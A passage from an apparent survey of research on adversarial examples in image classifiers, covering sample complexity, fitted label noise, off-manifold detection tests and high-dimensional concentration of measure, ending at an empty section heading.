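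Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier's score in favour of the correct class then averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it misclassifies roughly one fresh input in 20,000. But its weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4, although the true values have size 1, and the attacker can exploit a noisy weight as easily as a correct one. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 10,000 × 4, or about 20,000, which makes the classifier misclassify practically every input.

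If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in the weights falls from 5 to 0.5, and the weights' average size falls to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and hardly any inputs are misclassified. Clean accuracy doesn't reflect the improvement from the other 99 examples, because the ordinary error was already negligible after one.

In this calculation, 100 is the square root of the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for budgets up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, whatever its classifiers look like. With fewer than about

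$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, again up to a constant, the expected robust error is nearly 1/2, and a classifier that gives every input the same label does as well.

The lower bound holds because a small sample gives only a little information about θ, and the attacker can cancel it out. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard bell curve, and let z be the best estimate of θ after n noisy examples. When n is small, every coordinate of z is small too, because a few noisy examples are weak evidence for anything larger. If no coordinate exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Given only the sample, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can be expected to beat chance.

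This attacker needs to know the sample but not the classifier. One fixed shift per class works against all learning methods, and it works equally well if it moves the class averages instead of individual inputs. The lower bound therefore also covers a distribution shift that is not tailored to the classifier. In this model, the two parts of the explanation, a finite sample and a shifted distribution, together cause the errors.

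The result also refines the claim that adversarial examples are leftover sampling errors. The classifier built from one example has almost no estimation error measured by expected risk, but a great deal measured by adversarial risk. More data would remove its fragility, but at a different rate from its ordinary mistakes. The two-dimensional classifier f₂, by contrast, stays fragile after a billion examples because natural inputs never leave the line. Inputs in the Gaussian model vary in every direction, so the data eventually determine every weight. Photographs may well be in between, varying so little in some directions that a sample of ordinary size cannot determine the weights.

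### When a single example is enough

The need for extra data depends on details of the distribution that hardly affect clean accuracy. In Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. Linear classifiers again need roughly √d examples to become robust, and even then they resist only attacks with small budgets. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, one example is enough for any budget below 1, because rounding undoes the attack.

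MNIST digits are close to this case, since most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with fixed thresholding filters, and the network needed significantly fewer training digits to reach a given robust accuracy. With no other change to the model or its training, the filters gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

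They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. For each subset size, they took the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

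These experiments explain why networks that had learned to resist attacks on their training images were less robust on new ones. Ordinary ERM networks are usually vulnerable on their training images too, so this gap can't be their main problem. The √d rule also doesn't translate directly to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy than those in their model, and that prior knowledge built into a network could reduce the number of examples it needs. Their diagnosis suggests adding training data, and later researchers did so with generated images.

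### A network that fits the wrong labels

More data may not help if some of the labels are wrong, because a network with zero empirical risk has fitted the wrong labels too. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a simple case in which this does great damage. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white perfectly, even under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.9.

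Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, on 10,000 of these images until it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set. A change of 0.01 per pixel, a two-hundredth of the distance from black to white, was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one epoch, a single pass through the data.

In Nakkiran's interpretation, the network learns the correct boundary early and can then lower its training error further only by fitting the wrong labels. A black image labelled "white" lies among many correctly labelled black images and differs from them only in its pixel noise, so the network's output has to change very steeply to separate them. Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without pixel noise, the black images would be identical and no network could give them different labels, and without label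 noise, fitting the training data would not require different labels for them.

In this example, ERM is at fault. The linear classifier has an empirical risk of about 10%, because its predictions don't match the wrong labels, and no classifier has a lower expected risk. The fragile network has an empirical risk of 0.1%, so ERM selects it. Early stopping helps because it leaves some optimisation error, which keeps the network away from the fragile minimum.

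Nakkiran intended the example as an objection to Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that adversarial examples come from patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to reverse. The black and white images contain no such pattern. Nakkiran also built attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that do not transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results but replied that they had never claimed useful patterns were the only cause.

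### Theorems about fitted label noise

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can make any classifier fragile, whatever its design. "Benign overfitting" is the common observation that networks can fit noisy labels perfectly and still do well on new data. In a simple case of their theorem, natural inputs lie in k small balls of radius ρ. The balls are equally probable, and each contains inputs of only one true class. A random fraction η of the training labels is wrong. Once the number of examples m satisfies

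$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

every ball contains at least one mislabelled training example, with probability at least 1 − δ. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart. An attacker with a budget of 2ρ can therefore move any input onto a mislabelled example, where a classifier that fits the sample perfectly gives the wrong answer. With 1,000 balls, 1% of labels wrong and δ = 1%, this takes about 1.15 million examples. The classifier may be right everywhere else, in which case its expected risk is zero and its adversarial risk is 100%.

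Sanyal and colleagues also inspected real training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong, and found several mislabelled ones, even in MNIST. Adversarial training apparently does not fit some of the wrong labels. It also does not fit some rare but correctly labelled images, such as an unusual dog, which partly explains why it lowers clean accuracy. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust, and Sanyal and colleagues treat label noise as one of several causes.

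The assumption about balls is a strong one, and Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, managed to drop it. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 that it takes to cover all natural inputs. With at least

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, every classifier that fits the noisy sample has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4 for a budget of ρ, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution on a bounded region. The difficulty is the size of N, which can grow exponentially with the dimension. For MNIST with a budget of 0.2, a direct application of the theorem asks for a number of images with hundreds of digits. In experiments, label noise already harms robustness with 50,000.

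No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe a distribution on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisily labelled examples, where d is the number of dimensions, and still has almost no adversarial risk. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. In so many dimensions the examples are far apart, so a classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region with no other inputs nearby.

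### Does more data make it worse?

In regression, the task is to predict a number, such as a car's fuel economy, and noise in the training values plays the part of wrong labels. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting this noise can make the adversarial risk explode even when the true function is itself robust. That result concerns particular estimators. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the conclusion to every method that fits the training values exactly or nearly so, including neural networks. For n examples in d dimensions and a small budget r, the best worst-case adversarial risk that such a method can achieve is of the order

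$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} \;+\; n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} \;+\; n\,r^d$$

where β measures the smoothness of the true function. The attack itself costs the first term, since the true value changes a little as the input moves. The middle term is the ordinary error from a finite sample. Fitting the noise adds n r^d, which is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Without an attack this last term vanishes, in agreement with earlier proofs that exact fitting need not harm ordinary accuracy.

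The last term grows with n. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". For a fixed budget, more data put more noisy points within reach of each input. Once n r^d passes a certain level, the adversarial risk keeps growing, and a method that always predicts zero does better. In one of their simulations, going from 80 to 300 examples lowered the adversarial error from 0.19 to 0.12 for a method that smooths over the noise, but raised it from 1.23 to 2.25 for a method that fits every point. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, more data do remove the fragility, because their learner averages the noise away instead of fitting it.

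Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using data on 300 cars. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. The error under attack was lowest after about 20 epochs, and the ordinary error was lowest after about 30. As in Nakkiran's example, training should stop early for robustness, and here it should stop even earlier than for accuracy.

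Peng and Yang conclude that networks which fit their training data exactly cannot achieve the best possible robustness. But for images, the loss of robustness in their formula is tiny. With n = 50,000 examples, perturbations of up to r = 8/255 and d = 3,072 dimensions, n r^d is practically zero. Even if images varied in only ten directions, it would be less than one in a billion. This is a rough guide, because the formula leaves out constants and assumes inputs spread over the whole space. It still agrees with Paleka and Sanyal's sphere example that, in high dimensions, an attacker limited to small perturbations will almost never find a mislabelled training image within reach.

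Label noise matters there only if a network gives the wrong answer in a much larger region than it needs to fit the wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line. One classifier fits each mislabelled point with a tiny interval around it, so an attacker can exploit the error only from very close by. Another uses a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar that lies just above the line. A small upward push can then move any input under the bar into the region where the classifier is wrong. They suspect that neural networks behave more like the second classifier, because networks tend to vary smoothly away from the data.

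The wrong labels in real data sets also do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) labelled by human annotators, who got about 9% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. On both, networks that fitted these labels were more robust than networks that fitted random errors at the same rate, probably because people make most of their mistakes on unusual images, which have few others near them. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, so the few mistakes in the original labels are unlikely to explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile.

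## Are adversarial inputs outside the training distribution? Tests from 2017 on

If adversarial examples come from a shifted distribution, researchers should be able to tell them from natural inputs without knowing how the classifier labels them. The usual version of this idea, the off-manifold hypothesis, holds that networks learn to classify points on the data manifold well and that adversarial examples lie close to the manifold but not on it. From 2017 on, researchers tested this with two-sample statistics, models of how probable an image is, and artificial images whose distribution they knew exactly.

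### Telling adversarial from natural inputs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a two-sample test, which measures how much two batches of inputs differ and estimates how often a difference that large would arise if both came from the same distribution. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected a common distribution in all 200 repetitions. Detection needed 50 images for FGSM examples on MNIST, and 10 to 50 inputs for attacks on Android malware detectors and on a classifier of medical samples. An attack that changed about 20 pixels per digit needed 100 images, or 50 when they compared digits only within their original class. When they compared against the whole data set, the test did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit, even with 500 images.

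Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite training sample, from which a classifier learns only an approximation of the real distribution. They argue that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the learned one, since otherwise the classifier would classify them correctly. This doesn't show that adversarial examples lie outside the real distribution, because the same reasoning applies to a classifier's ordinary test errors. Those errors also have a different distribution from the data as a whole, but they are all natural inputs. A two-sample test can show that two distributions differ, but not whether one lies outside the other or only covers an unusual part of it.

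In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) measured the likelihood of individual images using a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. An image's likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its pixel values. They trained the PixelCNN on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, without using the attacks or the classifier. Images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than natural images. Song and colleagues compare this to training a classifier on handwritten digits and then testing it on photographs of house numbers.

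They also tried to undo the shift by changing each pixel value of an attacked image in turn, within a small range, to the one most probable under the PixelCNN. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 32% to 70%. This is better evidence than low likelihood alone, because it shows that moving an image back towards natural images often restores the right label.

Such detectors and repairs proved unreliable against attackers who knew about them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes misclassified images to which a PixelCNN assigns a higher likelihood than to the natural originals.

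A control experiment by Song and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood of the images but reduced accuracy far less, so leaving the distribution is not enough to cause an error. They suspect that many networks share a bias that makes only some departures from the data harmful.

The basic observation also holds in newer models. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a common space, shifted the image vectors towards directions that are rare among clean images.

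### Counting the directions off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that what matters is the codimension, the difference between the dimension d of the input space and the dimension k of the manifold. To resist a budget of ε in Euclidean distance, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all d dimensions, even if the manifold has only two. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of the tube's volume that lies within ε of at least one of n training points:

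$$\text{share covered} \;\le\; \frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{V}\cdot\frac{B_d}{B_{d-k}}$$

Here V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and B with a subscript is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that many dimensions. For a two-dimensional manifold, the ratio of the two ball volumes is 2π/d, so the bound is 2πε²n/(dV).

In one of their test problems, the two classes are parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. With a grid of 450 training points, every point on the squares is within distance 1 of an example. For ε = 1, the bound is about 3.5/d. In 502 dimensions, the training points therefore cover at most 0.7% of the tube, even though they leave no gaps on the squares themselves.

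However, a classifier can still be correct in regions that contain no training points. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors under attack on the two squares at any codimension tested, so the 450 training points were enough to determine a robust classifier. Neural networks trained on the same points were less robust, even with adversarial training, and became easier to attack as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, mainly at low codimension, but the adversarially trained network was still less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

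Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations for networks that separate two concentric circles. With codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. Only 11% of random directions in a plane would be that close, so the attacks clearly tend to point off the manifold. With codimension 500, the figure was 93%, which is no higher than chance, because practically every random direction in 501 dimensions is within 10° of perpendicular to a given curve.

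The same is true of images. If natural images vary locally in about 20 of 3,072 dimensions, the component of a random pixel change that lies along the manifold is only about 8% as long as the whole change. Nearly every small change to a photograph, including harmless noise, therefore moves it off the manifold. Showing that adversarial perturbations also do this doesn't distinguish them from other small changes.

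Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove that the codimension can matter for trained networks. In their model, the data form clusters that vary in few dimensions, and each cluster has its own fixed random offset in the full space. A trained two-layer ReLU network puts some weight on the directions off the manifold, because the offsets there differ between clusters. On natural inputs that weight contributes only a constant for each cluster, but an attacker can change the contribution freely. As the codimension grows, accuracy on natural inputs remains high while the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks, and in the max norm it shrinks towards zero. The two-dimensional classifier f₂ has the same weakness, but that example did not explain how training would produce it.

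They estimate that MNIST digits vary locally in 13 to 38 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images in 9 to 32, depending on the method. They also infer that needlessly high resolution makes networks more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits found no such effect for linear classifiers, so the inference may not hold for every classifier.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Testing whether adversarial examples also exist on the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set with a known manifold by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Each image is a known function of its letter, its font and the few numbers that set the transformation. When they attacked the pixels of an image and looked for the closest point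 on the manifold to the result, it was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had moved the image roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

Instead of the pixels, Stutz and colleagues then attacked the handful of numbers that generate each letter, so every image they tried was a letter the process could have produced. Misclassified images were considerably harder to find this way, but they exist, and they look like ordinary letters in a slightly different position. For handwritten characters, items of clothing and faces, where nobody knows the manifold, the researchers trained a generative model for each class and attacked its inputs. One of the misclassified images was a handwritten 8 that had lost its tail.

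Next they varied the size of the training set from 250 to 40,000 images. As it grew, the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together with the ordinary test error, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. If adversarial examples were mistakes left over from a finite sample, as claim (a) holds, both rates should have fallen. The claim holds for the on-manifold errors, which Stutz and colleagues call "merely generalization errors", but not for the adversarial pixel changes that started the discussion. Their networks were small and they allowed large perturbations on the letters, up to 0.3 of the pixel range, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger training sets.

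Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, came to a less comfortable conclusion for the off-manifold hypothesis. They attacked networks through generative models of real photographs and compared the results with PGD attacks on the pixels:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under attack through a generative model |
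|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Judging by these numbers, adversarial training on pixel attacks gives little protection against changes of another kind. But the two attacks have different budgets, so we can't conclude that the manifold is as dangerous as the space around it. The generative attack restricts how far the generative model's inputs can change, and, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a small change there can alter the image a great deal. The generative model also limits how natural the images can be.

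Their other experiment kept the Euclidean budget the same. For each class of CIFAR-10 images, they found the 500 directions in which the images vary most and the 500 in which they vary least, and confined the attack to one set or the other. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% along the directions of greatest variation and to 22% along those of least variation, whereas the off-manifold hypothesis would lead us to expect the larger drop along the directions of least variation.

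However, a flat space of 500 dimensions poorly approximates a curved manifold with perhaps 20 dimensions, and most directions within that space also lead away from natural images. The result counts against a narrower idea, that networks are fragile only in directions where the data barely vary, as in Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account. But attacks confined to those directions still fooled the network on more than three quarters of the images.

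### Errors inside a known distribution

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided approximations by rendering their own images. They generated about half a million training images from 40 three-dimensional models for each of 11 kinds of object, all with the same plain material and background. Ten parameters describe the camera, including its position, orientation and field of view, and eleven more describe each of up to four lights. The researchers drew all the parameters at random from fixed ranges, so they could check a new image's parameters to tell whether it belonged to the training distribution.

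Starting from a new image that the network classified correctly, they searched nearby camera or lighting settings for an error. The search uses no gradients. It tries a set of random variations, moves towards the more promising ones and repeats. For a ResNet18 it found an error from 71% of the starting images by changing the camera, with an average change of 1.83% of the available range. By changing the lighting it succeeded from 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. They also tested two networks designed to tolerate shifted images and three transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches:

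| Network | Accuracy on new images | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |
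| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

Madan and colleagues conclude that these errors cast doubt on every theory based on a difference between training and test distributions. They favour the explanation that in high dimensions most inputs lie close to a true class boundary, an idea that came from work on artificial data such as concentric spheres.

These results may simply reflect the networks' low accuracy. The networks get between 18% and 42% of ordinary images wrong, as the accuracy column shows, and Madan and colleagues found the ResNet's errors spread throughout the range of camera positions, with no clear pattern. When a quarter of all views lead to an error, it isn't surprising to find one close to a view that the network gets right. The search also succeeds less often on more accurate networks, as Stutz and colleagues had found for on-manifold attacks.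 A small movement of the camera can also change the pixels along an object's edges by far more than 8/255. The experiment therefore shows that inaccurate networks misclassify views close to ones they classify correctly, within their own training distribution, but not that this is why accurate networks fail under tiny changes to the pixels.

Madan and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates new views of a scene from a single picture, and fooled a ResNet18 and CLIP. They say they can't be sure these new views belong to the distribution.

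### Ten million points in 500 dimensions

The networks in their simulation classified more than 99% of fresh inputs correctly, so low accuracy is not an objection to it. Every coordinate is a random number between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, and a decision tree can separate the two easily. Yet unless the training set was very large, the search found an error near practically every correctly classified point, within the range of that point's class. In 20 dimensions the networks eventually became robust as the training set grew. In 100 dimensions this took nearly a hundred times as many training points, and in 500 dimensions 10 million were not enough.

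"Within the distribution" can mean in its support, the region where the density is above zero, or similar to a typical draw. Suppose a classifier assigns points to the lower class only if their coordinates average less than 9. It will misclassify a point whose 500 coordinates are all 9.5. That point is in the support because its coordinates are within the permitted range, and it has the same probability density as any other point of its class because the distribution is uniform. But it is nothing like a typical draw. The average of 500 random coordinates has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.26, so an average above 9 is about 35 standard deviations from the expected value, and no feasible sample would contain such a point.

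Madan and colleagues' plots show that the networks' errors lie next to the boundary between the classes, where random samples are extremely rare. The simulation is good evidence for claim (b), that an average loss does not effectively constrain a network's behaviour on improbable inputs. It also widens the claim, because the neglected inputs can lie on the manifold.

They also tested what determines whether a network becomes robust once it has enough data. They retrained a robust network for the 20-dimensional problem, changing one thing at a time. With a fresh training sample, the search succeeded from 8% of starting points. With the old sample and new random initial weights, it succeeded from 99%. The difference in robustness therefore came almost entirely from the initial weights rather than from which examples were in the sample. Even in a problem this simple, data alone cannot fully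 explain the fragility.

### An accurate network on a known manifold

The rendered images had a known distribution but no accurate classifier. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, had both. Each of their 60 × 60 pixel images shows a squiggly line, and the task is to say whether the line crosses itself. A computer generates each line from 1,200 random numbers and can work out the correct label after any change to those numbers. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, using each once, and it classified 98.75% of new images correctly.

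An attack on the pixels with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. An on-manifold attack, which changed the 1,200 numbers, reduced it to no lower than 94.8%, with the labels recomputed after each attack. Of the network's ordinary mistakes, 53% were very close to the true boundary between crossing and not crossing, compared with 6% of all images. The on-manifold attack also tended to succeed near that boundary, on lines that people find ambiguous, while the pixel attack succeeded almost everywhere, often on lines with an obvious crossing.

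This is strong evidence against claim (a) as an explanation of ordinary adversarial examples. Training on 66 million examples left little error from having a finite sample, yet the pixel attack still worked on most images. The result also counters the worry that Stutz and colleagues' networks were trained on too few images.

Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to every training image so that the training distribution included the attacked images. The noise had an expected length of 4.8, or 32 times the length of the attack. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again on difficult lines. This is an unusually direct test of claim (b), because the network, the task and the attack stayed the same and the only change was that the training distribution now gave some probability to the space around the images.

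When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images and scaled the attack to match, a model trained with noise was 88.52% accurate under attack. They note that noise training protects much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they expect the data it needs to grow quickly with the input dimension.

Training on more natural images doesn't fill this space either. CLIP learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, but Salvatore and colleagues found that its responses off the manifold are still almost arbitrary. They repeated their random-static experiment with CLIP, this time requiring the images to match a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" far better than natural images usually match a simple caption. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while real pictures of the same kind vary in about 20. A caption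 of random letters gave the same result.

### Can a single image be out of distribution?

Grosse and colleagues point out that their test cannot judge a single input, because one example gives almost no information about the distribution it came from. Kindermans and Staats say that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images, and ask instead whether an image lies on the manifold. That question can be answered for squiggles, but it is hard to settle for photographs, since lenses and image compression also leave small artefacts, and few tiny changes to a picture are strictly impossible. Handwritten digits are easier because some background pixels are the same in every image, so an attack that changes them produces an image of probability zero.

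Likelihood is a matter of degree, unlike membership in the support, but it can mislead about how typical an input is. If 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the single most likely result is all zeros. Yet real draws lie at a distance of about 55 from that point and practically never come closer than 50, so the most likely point is highly atypical. Misclassified images with a higher PixelCNN likelihood than natural ones therefore do not prove that adversarial examples occur among typical photographs. A low likelihood is only weak evidence that they don't, as the images with harmless noise showed.

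A whole set of inputs has a well-defined probability. A classifier's error set contains every input it gets wrong, and the probability of this set is the classifier's expected risk under the 0–1 loss. The squiggle network was wrong on 1.25% of new images, so all its errors, adversarial or not, have a combined probability of about 1.25%. Any accurate classifier's adversarial examples must therefore be improbable as a group, wherever they lie. The off-manifold hypothesis is the stronger claim that they are improbable because natural inputs don't reach the region where they lie, rather than because they are a small share of natural inputs.

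For pixel attacks on letters and squiggles, where the manifold is known, that is correct. For photographs it is likely, but Xiao and colleagues' results show how much the answer depends on how the manifold is approximated. Claim (a) accounts for many of the errors on the manifold, which became rarer in Stutz and colleagues' experiments as the training set grew. It probably also accounts for many of the errors on Madan and colleagues' rendered images. Claim (b) has the best support, from the two squares, the 500-dimensional simulation and above all the squiggles. Claim (c), that attackers supply inputs from a different distribution, is true of the attacks that Grosse, Song and their colleagues detected, but it explains little by itself, because random noise also shifts the distribution and networks usually still classify noisy inputs correctly.

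## High-dimensional geometry, 2018 to 2026

If adversarial examples are errors left over from training, the few inputs that an accurate classifier gets wrong must lie close to nearly all the others. This is common in high dimensions, and for some distributions no classifier can avoid it. In 2018 several research groups argued from this that a small error rate is enough to produce adversarial examples, without any special flaw in training or network design.

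### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For large n, each coordinate roughly follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. 95% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

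Now colour the southern hemisphere and extend the coloured area northwards by 0.1. On an ordinary globe the colour then covers 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions it covers almost 99%, because hardly any points lie further north. An isoperimetric inequality extends this to other shapes: of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when extended. Any set that covers half the sphere, however scattered, therefore lies within 0.1 of almost every point. This is concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a simple bound for the share of the sphere within ε of such a set:

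$$\text{share} \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Much smaller sets also come close to most points. Among sets of a given size, a round cap stays furthest from the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, the northern coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A cap around the north pole that covers 0.1% of the sphere contains the points whose northern coordinate exceeds 3.09 standard deviations, or about 0.14. Most points lie near the equator, so the average point is about 0.14 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Extending the cap by 0.14 makes it cover half the sphere, and another 0.1 makes it cover almost 99%.

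For any classifier that gets 0.1% of inputs on this sphere wrong, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most about 0.14.

### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, each used once. The network made no errors on 20 million new points.

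They then searched for errors with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step. This kept the search on the sphere where it started, so the true class couldn't change and every point visited was a possible natural input. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. So although fewer than about one in 10 million random inputs were misclassified, there were errors close to typical inputs and on the data manifold.

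In a random two-dimensional slice, the network's decision boundary looks almost perfect, forming a circle between the two spheres. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network assigns the entire outer circle to the inner sphere. Random points almost never fall near such a slice. The effect also depends on the dimension. With the same training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, and in 100 dimensions the errors it found were about 0.7 away.

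Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance d(E) from a point on the inner sphere to the error set E has an upper limit that depends only on the dimension and the error rate μ(E). Up to a constant factor, which their simulations put close to 1, the limit is

$$d(E)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt n}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 0.1%, for example, corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. The limit rises very slowly as classifiers improve. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the limit, from 0.10 to 0.21.

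They also trained 60 networks of three designs on samples of different sizes and measured both quantities during training. The distances were always close to the limit, whether the network had a single hidden layer or eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. On this task, then, the networks' errors are about as far from typical points as their error rate allows, so the only way to make such a network much more robust is to make it more accurate.

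### Accurate answers from wrong coefficients

The smallest of the three designs reveals how a network can be so accurate and still have errors. Its hidden units square their inputs, and after a rotation of the axes it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

and answers "inner sphere" when the result is negative. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one. The network is right everywhere exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1.

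With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, all 500 coefficients ended up within the range. With a fixed sample of a million points, more than 300 ended up outside it, yet Gilmer and colleagues saw no errors when they tested the network on 20 million fresh points.

Suppose that half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has its squared length spread almost evenly over the axes, so the weighted sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The classifier errs only if the sum is above 1, which is ten standard deviations away. But an attacker can cause an error at a typical point by moving it about 0.36 along the sphere, towards the axes with the larger coefficient. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier of this kind could ignore 62% of the coordinates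 and still err only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs.

In another experiment, the network was trained further after starting with correct coefficients. The average loss on test points fell, but the coefficients drifted out of the correct range, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss even if it causes errors on points that almost never occur, so training created errors that the network did not have at the start.

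### Theorems for any classifier

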